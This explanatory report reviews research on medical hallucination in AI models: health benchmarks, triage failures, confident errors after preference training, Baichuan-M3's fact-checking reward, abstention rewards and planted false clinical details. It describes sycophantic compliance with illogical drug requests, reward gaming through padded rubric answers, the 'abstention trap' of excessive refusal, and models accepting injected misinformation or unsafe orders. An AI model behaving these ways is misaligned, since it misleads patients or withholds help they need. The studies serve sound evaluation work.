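The fall can't be attributed to RLHF alone. OpenAI explains that the physicians' feedback becomes rubrics, or lists of grading criteria, which researchers use to measure responses. This is a broader use than fitting a reward model to comparisons. The company attributes its progress in health to more capable models as well as to the physicians' work, and it released GPT-5.5 Instant during the two months. Separating the two causes would require comparing the same model with and without the physicians' feedback, and nobody has published such a comparison.

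### Scores for GPT-5.5 Instant and later models

OpenAI also publishes test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Its main health test, HealthBench, uses realistic conversations and rubrics written by physicians. HealthBench Hard contains difficult cases, and HealthBench Professional covers questions from clinicians. The table's scores, out of 100, come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August.

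| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 49.6 | 51.4 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 20.2 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Professional | 32.9 | 38.4 | 44.1 | 54.0 |

These scores include a correction for length because longer answers can satisfy more of a rubric without being more useful. On HealthBench Professional, a response loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5 Instant's responses averaged 2,775 characters, so its raw score of 40.7 falls by about 2.3 points to 38.4. Training a model on such rubrics without a correction would reward longer answers.

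GPT-5.5 Instant gained less than two points on HealthBench, even though flagged factual errors in real use had dropped sharply. This may be partly because HealthBench also grades communication and completeness. Its gain of 5.5 points on HealthBench Professional mostly reversed an earlier decline, since the older GPT-5.1 Instant had scored 37.6. GPT-5.6 Sol improved more, scoring almost 16 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant on that test.

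OpenAI measures hallucination separately in its system cards. A grading model with web access checks answers for factual errors on three sets of prompts: ordinary conversations with many factual claims, conversations in which users had reported an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Instant made significantly fewer errors than GPT-5.3 Instant, especially on the medical, legal and financial set. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. GPT-5.6 Luna's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial set and about 30% lower on the other two.

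OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the next model a HealthBench Professional score of 64.7, compared with 60.5 for a version of GPT-5.6 Sol in the same set of tests. On conversations in which users had flagged mistakes, GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors and was less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. These are clear improvements, but like the 71% fall, they reflect everything that changed between models, and the hallucination tests don't measure how much harm the remaining errors could do.

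### The ChatGPT Health triage test

A factually accurate answer can still endanger a patient if it gets the urgency wrong. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) examined this risk in ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched in January 2026. The study appeared in February, before GPT-5.5 Instant existed.

Clinicians wrote 60 short cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 prompts, the system chose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. In 52% of the responses to emergencies, it chose a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. In 65% of the responses to cases that needed only care at home, it recommended more urgent care than necessary,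 mostly a routine appointment.

The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, which covered only two conditions, each described with and without test results. ChatGPT Health underestimated a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in five of 32. In an additional test with stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it recognized the emergency in all 128 responses. Across all six conditions, it underestimated the emergency in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. The study therefore reveals a serious weakness with emergencies that are still developing, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

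The mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. In one answer about asthma, the system correctly described slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then reasoned that this didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. A fact checker could have approved each statement without catching the dangerous recommendation.

Irrelevant information could also change the response. When a 27-year-old patient described thoughts of taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses. When the patient added that their laboratory results were normal, the banner appeared in none of 16 responses.

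According to Medical Economics, OpenAI objected that people normally use ChatGPT Health in longer conversations, where they can answer follow-up questions. A later experiment partly supports the objection. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave the original cases to six leading models in four formats and found no stable rate of underestimated emergencies. In a related test with an asthma case, three models were right at most 24% of the time when they had to choose a letter, but always right when they could answer freely. The forced choice clearly accounts for much of the 52%, although a patient who reads a free answer still has to work out how urgent the problem is.

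In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) independently tested a newer model, ChatGPT-5.5, in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. They asked it 150 questions about breathing and lung problems and collected free-form answers. They used ChatGPT's public website, so they couldn't confirm the exact version. Two respiratory physicians, who didn't know which model had written the answers, judged 88% clinically acceptable and found a major safety error in 3.3%. ChatGPT underestimated the urgency in 4.7% of all answers and in 8% of answers to high-risk questions.

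Those rates are far below 52%, but the questions were different, so the comparison doesn't measure how much ChatGPT improved. The 8% is also only four of 50 answers. All four concerned patients who needed immediate emergency care, for whom even a low error rate matters. Xiao and colleagues conclude that such models should not decide on emergency care by themselves.

### More confident errors after training

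A model that makes fewer errors isn't necessarily easier to supervise, because the errors that remain may be harder to spot. Huang and colleagues compared five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, before and after post-training (supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training). Each model answered 22,267 trivia questions, many about obscure people and works. The researchers measured a model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the answer's tokens, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if that confidence was at least 0.95.

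Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. One model named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with 99% confidence. But the trained models were also confident more often when they were right, so the last two columns of the table show the share of confident answers that were wrong.

| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Wrong among confident answers before (%) | Wrong among confident answers after (%) |
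|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6 | 10.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7 | 23.5 |

A well-calibrated model should be wrong on no more than about 5% of the answers it gives with at least 95% confidence. All five models met that standard before post-training, and none did afterwards. If a hospital accepted every answer the post-trained models gave with that much confidence, between one in ten and one in four would be wrong.

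The exact figures are uncertain because the paper's results are inconsistent. In the appendix, Qwen3-8B's confident errors increase 10 times, from 92 to 924, instead of 35 times. Accuracy falls by 8 to 11 percentage points after post-training in the main results, but rises for every model listed in the appendix. Both sets of figures still show many more confident errors after post-training, and a manual review of 500 of these errors confirmed that nearly all were real.

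Training stages other than preference training also increase confident errors. The researchers followed one version of Llama-3.1-8B through each stage of its training. Confident errors rose from 63 to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, to 621 after DPO, a form of preference training, and to 852 after a last stage that rewarded answers a program could check. DPO added the most errors, but less than half of the total increase.

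The chat format also contributes to the increase in confident errors. Huang and colleagues argue that changes to the model's parameters explain most of the increase, since trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the originals when the researchers removed the usual chat format. Yet removing it eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral-7B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. The distinction makes little practical difference to patients, who use these models as chatbots, but it means that changing the training method may not solve the whole problem.

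### Why confident errors escape the usual checks

When the researchers asked the same questions ten more times, with some randomness, the models gave the same wrong answer for 68% of the confident errors. Semantic entropy measures disagreement between a model's repeated answers, so it misses errors that the models repeat. Its AUROC fell from 0.78 in the original models to 0.51 in the trained ones, barely better than guessing.

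The 0.51 should not be taken as a general measure of how well semantic entropy works. The paper doesn't make clear which answers the figure covers, and its other tests of error detectors used only answers with at least 95% confidence, which are the hardest to sort. Semantic entropy often did much better in the medical exam tests of Penny-Dimri and colleagues and of Testoni and Calixto, whose models had also been post-trained. It can therefore be useful overall but still fail to detect errors made with high confidence.

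Other checks during use did little better. Huang and colleagues tried five, including asking the model to review its answer, and required each to keep at least 97% of the correct answers. Under that requirement, none removed more than about 8% of the confident errors. In one case, self-review removed nearly all of them, but only because the model withdrew almost all its answers, keeping only 1.9% of the correct ones. Even when the researchers gave Mistral-7B passages that contained the right answers, about 30% of its confident errors remained.

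Even after ten rounds of DPO, a simple probe trained on the model's activations separated confident errors from confident correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.8. The activations evidently still contain some sign of the error when the model's repeated answers no longer reveal it.

### A limit on preference training

The DPO loss is part of the cause. The quantity inside σ, here called the margin, measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at 2 and 0.02 at 4, and it never reaches zero. Training can therefore always lower the loss a little by widening the margin, even when the model lacks the knowledge to justify greater confidence.

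Huang and colleagues propose a ceiling on the margin:

ceiling = 3.8 × e^(−H / ln|V|)

H is the entropy of the starting model's probabilities for the first token of the answer, and |V| is the number of tokens the model can choose from, so ln|V| is the highest possible entropy. The ceiling falls from 3.8 if the starting model was certain to about 1.4 if it was completely unsure. Once a comparison reaches its ceiling, it no longer pushes the model to become more confident.

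In the main test, on Mistral-7B, the model made 1,559 confident errors with the ceiling, 35.3% fewer than the 2,409 it made with ordinary DPO. This was a deliberate stress test in which the model went through the same training data eight times. After one pass, the reduction was only 2.4%. The model had made 1,615 confident errors before this extra round of training, so the ceiling mainly stopped further training from adding more. The count remained far above the low counts from before post-training. Accuracy stayed at 47.6% with the ceiling but fell to 43.8% with ordinary DPO.

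### Does this apply to the largest models?

The effect probably has the same direction in larger models, but its size may differ. OpenAI's GPT-4 also became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. Among the models Huang and colleagues tested, the larger Qwen3-14B made more confident errors than Qwen3-8B.

Still, the experiment differs from clinical use in ways that favour errors. The prompts asked for only a name, which discouraged the models from saying that they didn't know. The strongest current models know many more obscure facts than a 14-billion-parameter model, can search the web, and may have been rewarded in training for declining to answer. Their training procedures also differ, and developers don't publish most of them in detail.

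OpenAI's falling error rates don't show whether confident errors have become less common, because they don't separate confident errors from uncertain ones. Suppose an older model made 100 errors, 20 of them confident, and a newer one makes 40, of which 30 are confident. The newer model is more accurate, but a safeguard that checks only uncertain answers would miss 30 errors instead of 20. To rule this out, developers would need to publish the error rate among each model's most confident health answers.

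### Sycophancy

Training for approval can also teach a model to agree with people when they are wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. A sycophantic model can state something false even when it has the right information, so retrieving the fact from a knowledge base may add little.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested this with drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. Tylenol, for example, is a brand of acetaminophen, so a request to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol makes no sense. The researchers had already established that the models could match such names almost perfectly. Given requests of this kind for 50 drugs, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50, and Llama3-8B complied with 47. Llama3-70B did best, but still rejected fewer than half.

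The study tested only finished models, so it can't show that RLHF caused the behaviour, although Chen and colleagues think training for helpfulness is responsible. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less prone to it. But patients often ask questions that contain a mistake, and someone who believes that a drug's two names refer to different drugs could take a double dose.

Changing the prompt helped a great deal. When the prompt explicitly allowed refusal, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32. When it also included a reminder to recall the facts about the drugs, both models rejected 47 and correctly explained that the two names meant the same drug. Llama3-8B also refused more often, but usually without giving the right reason. The reminder has limited practical value because whoever writes the prompt has to know in advance which fact the user will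 get wrong.

Further training worked more generally. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B on 300 illogical requests paired with clear refusals, then tested them on 100 such requests about cancer drugs that weren't in the training examples. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 100, up from 12, and gave the right reason for 79. Llama3-8B rejected 99, up from 30. The models also rejected more illogical requests on other subjects, such as writers and their pen names, and their scores on general and medical knowledge tests barely fell.

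The training made both models more likely to refuse reasonable requests. GPT-4o-mini fulfilled only 15 of 20, and Llama3-8B only 12. Chen and colleagues consider this an acceptable balance because the models always explained their refusals, but a patient whose reasonable question was refused would still have gone without an answer.

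## Training against a fact checker: Baichuan-M3

Human raters can reward accuracy only when they recognize it, but a fact-checking program can look up each claim. The Chinese company Baichuan used such a program to train Baichuan-M3, an open medical model with 235 billion parameters. During training, the program checked the model's answers, and unconfirmed claims lowered the reward. The finished model works without the checker.

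### Why Baichuan added a factual reward

Baichuan's previous medical model, M2, learned mainly from rubrics. Each criterion in a rubric has a weight between −10 and 10, positive for desirable content and negative for faults, and an LLM judge decides whether the answer meets it. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, define the resulting task reward as

task reward = (Σ w a − Σ negative w) / Σ |w|

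Here w is a criterion's weight, and a is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a rubric for chest pain gives 10 for advice to call an ambulance, 5 for asking what drugs the patient takes and −5 for false reassurance. An answer that gives only that advice scores (10 + 5)/20, or 0.75.

Once a model meets the common criteria, it can gain only a little more, and M2 tended to seek those gains by adding rarer clinical details. This raised the risk of hallucination, since a model is more likely to guess about rare details. A later experiment on M3 showed the same effect. When the researchers continued training with the task reward alone, the HealthBench score reached about 68, but the hallucination rate rose to about 8%.

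### Checking thousands of claims during training

The fact checker first splits each answer into atomic claims. GPT-5 did this well but was too slow to use during training, so the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate it. The small model found 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 found, up from 30.5% before this training. A version four times as large reached only 73.0%. The small model therefore missed more than a quarter of the claims GPT-5 found, and training would not have penalized Baichuan-M3 for any of those that were false.

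A search agent (a language model that can run several searches in a row) then looks for evidence in clinical guidelines and other authoritative sources. It decides when it has enough evidence and labels the claim Supported, Refuted or Uncertain.

One round of training can produce thousands of claims, and a live search for each would take too long and cost too much. The researchers therefore stored earlier verdicts in a two-level cache. The first level reuses a verdict when a new claim matches an old one word for word. The second compares embeddings and reuses the verdict of a claim with nearly the same meaning. Verdicts can often be reused because a model's different answers to one question repeat many of the same claims. As the cache filled up, the share of claims it could settle rose from under 40% to around 80%, and the cache cut outside searches by about 85%.

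Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the second level can treat claims with slightly different doses as the same. If the cache holds "levofloxacin 750 mg once a day" as Supported, "levofloxacin 750 mg twice a day" might receive the same label, although it doubles the daily dose. The researchers rely on their factual reward calculation to limit the damage. But it also groups claims by similarity and has no separate step for comparing numbers, so it probably doesn't solve the problem for doses.

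### Combining accuracy with usefulness

The obvious way to train a model for factual accuracy is to penalize it by the share of its claims that are false. But the model can reduce this penalty without correcting any false claims. If two of its ten claims are false, adding ten true but useless ones cuts the share from 20% to 10%. It can also write very little, which avoids errors but leaves out information a patient needs.

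To discourage padding, Dou and colleagues group claims that mean the same thing and keep one from each group. They then calculate

factual reward = −(total weight of Refuted and Uncertain claims) / (total weight of all claims)

A claim's weight is its highest cosine similarity to any sentence in the answer. Suppose an answer has three claims with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If only the first is false, the factual reward is −0.9/2.4, or −0.38. If only the last is false, it is −0.29.

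The grouping stops a model from gaining by repeating one true statement in different words, but under the formula it can still gain by adding true statements on different subjects. The weights are a crude measure of importance because they depend on how closely a claim matches the text, not on what could happen to the patient if the claim is wrong.

To discourage answers that are too short, the researchers apply the factual penalty fully only when the answer is otherwise good:

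total reward = task reward + λ × factual reward, where λ = σ(10 × (task reward − 0.85) / 0.2)

The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that RLHF uses to turn scores into probabilities. At a task reward of 0.75, λ is below 0.01, so training barely penalizes false claims. λ is 0.5 at a reward of 0.85 and above 0.99 at a reward of 0.95.

This lets the model learn to give useful answers before the penalty pushes it to be accurate. But the penalty rises so steeply with the task reward that a better answer can receive a lower total reward. For example, if two answers both have a factual reward of −0.2, one with a task reward of 0.80 receives a total of about 0.78, while one with a task reward of 0.90 receives only about 0.72. The penalty for false claims is also close to zero on questions that the model answers badly, which may include those where a patient most needs protection.

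The adjustable penalty reduced hallucinations about as much as a fixed one and kept the HealthBench score at about 66.5. The fixed penalty severely lowered that score.

### Half as many refuted claims

Dou and colleagues measured hallucination by checking the claims in models' answers to HealthBench questions. In their overall hallucination rate, each Refuted claim counts as one error and each Uncertain claim as half an error.

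| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims (%) | Uncertain claims (%) | Overall rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73 | 5.43 | 8.4 |
| M3 without the factual reward | 66.2 | 4.68 | 3.64 | 6.5 |
| M3 with the factual reward | 65.1 | 2.45 | 2.07 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning) | 63.3 | 2.37 | 2.78 | 3.8 |

The factual reward cut Refuted claims by 48% and Uncertain claims by 43%, while the HealthBench score fell by only 1.1 points. This is stronger evidence about training than OpenAI's 71% fall in flagged errors, because it compares versions of one model with and without the reward. M3 had a slightly lower overall rate than GPT-5.2, but only because it made fewer Uncertain claims.

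At a rate of 2.45%, an answer with 40 claims would contain about one Refuted claim on average. The percentages don't show how many of these errors were dangerous, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that rare high-risk errors remain.

The researchers then used knowledge probes to test whether M3's claims matched what the model appeared to believe internally. Agreement was 88.3% for Supported claims. For Refuted claims, it rose to 44.9% with the factual reward. When a Refuted claim matches the model's internal belief, the model seems to have learned something false and repeated it. The rise suggests that training mainly removed errors in which the model had the right information but wrote something else. It taught M3 to use its existing knowledge more reliably and added little new knowledge.

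Dou and colleagues describe the remaining errors as predominantly "honest", but only 44.9% are, which is less than half. Still, semantic entropy often misses false facts a model has learned, so if the factual reward mostly removes other errors, self-monitoring may detect a smaller share of those that remain. Correcting learned false facts would take new training data or a source the model can consult when it answers.

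### The benchmark reuses the training verifier

The hallucination benchmark, HealthBench-Hallu, uses a stronger version of the fact checker used to train M3. GPT-5 extracts the claims, so the benchmark can catch errors that the smaller extractor missed. The benchmark also runs live searches instead of using the cache, which avoids the confusion between similar doses.

However, the method of searching and judging is otherwise the same, so M3 could have learned to satisfy this particular checker. If the search agent relies on an outdated guideline, training rewards M3 for repeating the old advice, and the benchmark then counts that advice as correct. GPT-5.2 was not trained against this checker, so the comparison may favour M3.

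In an independent test, clinicians would check answers to new patient questions against sources they chose, without knowing which version of M3 wrote each answer. They would also need to record omissions and how severe each error was. If M3 still made about half as many errors with the factual reward as without it, the improvement would extend beyond Baichuan's checker.

*G-CARL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial test of this kind on models from the research group of the Chinese company Baidu. The models explain medical reports to patients. Like M3, they were trained against a claim checker, which here used drug labels, textbooks and guidelines. The checker also checked whether each claim was relevant to the patient's report or question. True but irrelevant claims earned no reward, which closes the loophole that M3's formula leaves open. The reward also included a target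 number of valid claims, so very short answers scored badly.

Three clinicians compared anonymous answers to 250 cases that the models had not seen in training. On medical accuracy, they preferred the claim-trained model in 136 cases and the alternative in 85, which is still about a third of the cases. The result is encouraging because the clinicians had no part in the automatic checking, but their preferences don't show how many errors either model's answers contained.

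Baichuan has continued to report low hallucination rates for newer models. M3 Plus, released nine days after M3, had a rate of 2.6%, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】百川智能時隔9天升級發布M3 Plus新模型，API調用降價70%* (2026). In June, M4 had a rate of 3.3%, compared with 3.8% for GPT-5.5 and 6.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Yang Liang's *百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4* (2026). The reported rates don't fall steadily from one release to the next, since M4's is higher than M3 Plus's and only slightly lower than M3's 3.5%.

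### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

M3's factual reward penalizes false claims but gives no credit for admitting ignorance. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler reward for short factual questions: +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.

The middle value matters because the training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and makes the model more likely to give those that score above the group's average. Suppose the group has two answers, "I don't know" and a wrong one. If both score −1, the model learns nothing from the comparison. If "I don't know" scores 0 instead, the average is −0.5, so the model becomes more likely to decline. If most answers in a group are right, the average is above 0, and the model becomes less likely to decline.

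The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and tested it on CRAG, a set of questions designed to test retrieval. When the model had retrieved passages to answer from, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Without passages, wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, but right answers also fell, from 40.1% to 38.7%. The trained model also made fewer errors among its confident answers, whereas preference training can increase confident errors.

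Kalai and colleagues' scoring proposal starts from the required certainty and works out the penalty. The same arithmetic in reverse shows how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k. If the chance of being right is p, the average reward for answering is

p − k(1 − p) = p(1 + k) − k

This is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With TruthRL's penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile when p is above 50%, which is far too low a threshold for a drug dose. A penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 90%, and a penalty of 99 raises it to 99%.

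Developers can also change the reward for declining. If declining earns r, answering is worthwhile only when p is greater than (k + r)/(1 + k). With k at 1, a reward of 0.5 for declining raises the threshold from 50% to 75%. When Wei and colleagues tried this, wrong answers fell further, from 19.4% to 15.8%, but the model declined 33.7% of questions instead of 24.0%. They preferred a reward of 0 because their main score gave a wrong answer the same weight as a right one, but a hospital might reasonably choose the more cautious version.

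### When models decline too often

A model that can't tell which of its answers are right may do best by declining every question. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical entrance-exam questions, with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers and various rewards for declining. The second column of the table gives the threshold from the formula above, and the other figures are percentages of all questions.

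| Reward for declining | Certainty needed (%) | Granite 2B: right | Granite 2B: declined | Qwen 4B: right | Qwen 4B: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 49.1 | 0 | 60.6 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5 | 46.4 | 7 | 60.0 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 15.0 | 78 | 55.7 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 0 | 100 | 48.0 | 41 |

Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly. If it had that chance of being right on every question, answering would be better than declining at a threshold of 37.5% but not at 50%, and its behaviour changed abruptly between those two settings. Qwen started at 67.5% and changed more gradually. At the highest reward, its wrong answers fell to 10.3%, but it also gave fewer right ones. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little. Granite's change from almost never declining to always declining is far too large to be chance.

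Training can also teach a model to decline questions it could have learned to answer. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. Early in training, many groups of sampled responses contain only wrong answers and refusals. Declining always scores above average in such a group, so the model declines more and more before it has learned to find the right answers. In one run with TruthRL's reward, Llama-3.1-8B soon declined every question. Its responses then all earned the same reward, which left nothing to compare, so learning stopped.

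KARL's reward for refusing to answer depends on what the model can currently do. If at least one of the model's sampled answers to a question is right, refusing earns the same reward as a wrong answer. If none is right, refusing earns +1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use a simpler reward, in which wrong answers and refusals both earn 0, so groups of samples that contain only those two have no effect on training. The second stage uses KARL's reward for every question.

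The researchers trained the models on general questions and then tested them on other subjects, including biomedicine. The table shows Llama's results on the biomedical questions.

| Training | Right (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) | Wrong among answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 55.8 | 0.3 | 43.9 | 44.0 |
| TruthRL's reward | 39.0 | 57.0 | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| KARL | 57.7 | 32.8 | 9.5 | 14.1 |

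KARL avoided most of the unnecessary refusals and ranks well above TruthRL on Gao and colleagues' reliability score, but it gave more than twice as many wrong answers as TruthRL. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, TruthRL would score about +3 points per 100 questions and KARL about −28, so declining every question would score higher than KARL. Neither model was trained with so large a penalty, but a method that does better on a general measure can still be worse when errors are very harmful.

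KARL's reward can also encourage risky guesses. If one answer in eight is right, the reward favors answering, even though the model is usually wrong. Further training may make the right answer more common, but until it does, a patient would be safer with a refusal.

These rewards also depend on accurate marking. When Wei and colleagues replaced their LLM judge with a simple rule-based checker, the model declined about 96% of the questions and got none right. A checker that rejects correct answers because of their wording trains a model to decline questions.

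Medical advice is harder to mark than a short factual answer because it can contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward with only three outcomes is poorly suited to long answers. A doctor may want a model to explain a treatment but decline to give a dose it doesn't know, and the model can't learn which parts to leave out from a single mark for the whole answer.

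## False details planted in clinical notes

A model that has learned to decline questions it can't answer may still make mistakes if a question contains something false. Patients misremember, doctors mistype and dictation software mishears, so some false details will end up in a model's input. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a group of hospitals in New York, planted such details to see how language models would respond.

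### One invented term in each case

A team led by Mahmud Omar published the first experiment in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. The team wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented test, sign or disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers gave the cases to six models and counted an error when a model repeated the invented detail as real or elaborated on it.

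Error rates ranged from 50% for the best model to 82% for the worst. The average was 65.9%, according to Respan's *Clinical AI Hallucination*, a software vendor's summary of the experiment. In many of the errors, the models did much more than repeat the false detail. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes them confidently explaining conditions and treatments that don't exist.

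The team then added one line to the prompt, warning that the information might be inaccurate. The vendor Respan puts the average error rate with this warning at 44.2%, a third lower than without it. Eyal Klang, a senior author, told Mount Sinai that the warning cut errors "nearly in half", which overstates the reduction if Respan's averages are right. By either account, the models still accepted a large share of the false details.

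Respan also reports that lowering the temperature made no difference. This fits how temperature works, because a lower temperature makes a model's most likely reply even more likely, which helps only when that reply is right. For example, at a temperature of 1, a model might have an 80% chance of beginning its reply by explaining the invented sign and a 20% chance of questioning it. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities and rescales them, so the chance of explaining the sign rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%.

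### GPT-5 and the one-line warning

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on GPT-5. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With a cautionary prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 7.67%. The journal npj Digital Medicine published the work in 2026.

The drop is more informative than the comparison with GPT-4o. A general warning contains no medical facts, so GPT-5 must already have been able to treat most of the invented terms as doubtful. Without the warning, it usually accepted them. This resembles the sycophancy that Chen and colleagues found with brand-name and generic drugs.

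The 7.67% result doesn't show whether GPT-5 could tell invented terms from real ones. A model that questioned every unusual detail would also score well, but a doctor who had to confirm each rare but real disease would soon remove the warning. Testing for this would require a second set of cases with rare, real terms and a count of how often the model wrongly doubts them.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and no results on this test seem to be public for later models. The Mount Sinai researchers have tested warnings on a related problem, in a September 2026 study in *Communications Medicine*. They gave 20 open-weight models instructions that conflicted with patient safety, such as skipping recommended blood tests to reduce workload. UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices* explains that the models chose among four actions, including obeying the instruction, keeping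 to the recommended monitoring and asking a clinician.

A short safety reminder lowered the share of harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved, according to Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*. The effect was much smaller than GPT-5's, but the models had to resist an order rather than notice an invented word. Warnings take almost no effort to add and usually help, but their effect varies too widely for a hospital to assume a figure from another model or task.

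### False advice in real discharge notes

Most false medical statements use real words. In a larger study, published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026, Omar's team tested such statements in three kinds of text. For the first, two physicians took real discharge notes from the MIMIC database and added one false recommendation to each. For the second, physicians selected 140 health myths from more than 760 posts on public forums. The third consisted of invented cases, 300 of them according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*.

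Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the study covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai's announcement gives nine models and more than a million prompts. Across all three kinds of text, the models accepted about 32% of the false claims. They accepted 46.1% of those in discharge notes but 8.9% of those from Reddit. One altered note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary advice.

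These rates are more troubling than they look because, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, the basic prompt asked the models to identify incorrect or fabricated information. A model asked only to summarize a note does not get that instruction. GPT-4o accepted only 10.6% of the false claims here, but it accepted 53% of the invented terms in the earlier experiment, where the basic prompt did not tell it to look for errors. The instruction may explain only part of the gap, because the planted details also differed.

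Klang concludes that whether these models accept a claim depends more on how it is written than on whether it is correct. The gap between discharge notes and Reddit is weak evidence for this, because the two sets contained different claims. Forum myths, such as the use of garlic as a rectal remedy, are often outlandish, and the models' training text probably includes many articles that debunk them. The discharge-note advice about cold milk is milder and less well known. The invented cases also cast doubt on the conclusion, because the models accepted few of the false claims in them even though physicians had checked that the cases were clinically realistic.

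To test wording better, the researchers kept each claim the same and changed only how the prompt presented it, using ten kinds of faulty argument. The models accepted a claim more often when the prompt added a senior clinician's endorsement or a warning that ignoring the claim could have serious consequences. However, the endorsement made no material difference to the Reddit myths, so authority seems to sway models mainly when a claim is already plausible. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* reports that, in tests on medical images, a user posing as a senior physician was also the most effective at getting models to abandon correct answers.

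Most of the other arguments either lowered acceptance or made no significant difference. When the prompt claimed that many people supported a statement, acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points, to about one in eight. The models also had to report whether the prompt contained a fallacy, so an obviously bad argument may have hinted that something was wrong.

Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. Models adapted for medicine did consistently worse than general ones, according to a Lancet commentary reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center as *Large language models and misinformation*. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused almost every request.

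### An invented sign against the four remedies

Suppose a note says that a breathless patient has a cardiac spiral sign, and a doctor asks a model for the likely cause. The model replies that the sign points to a leaking heart valve. No study appears to have tested all four remedies on such a case, so what follows is mostly inferred from how they work.

Repeated sampling would help only if the model accepted a false detail in some samples and questioned it in others. GPT-5's 65% acceptance rate fits two patterns. If it had a 65% chance of accepting each false detail in any sample, ten samples would all accept one only about 1% of the time (0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.013), and their disagreement would usually reveal the problem. If it always accepted 65% of the false details and never accepted the others, repeated sampling would reveal nothing. The study of safety reminders suggests the second pattern may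 be closer to the truth, since 80.4% of its groups of ten runs gave the same category of response every time. But that study tested obedience to unsafe orders, so the comparison is loose.

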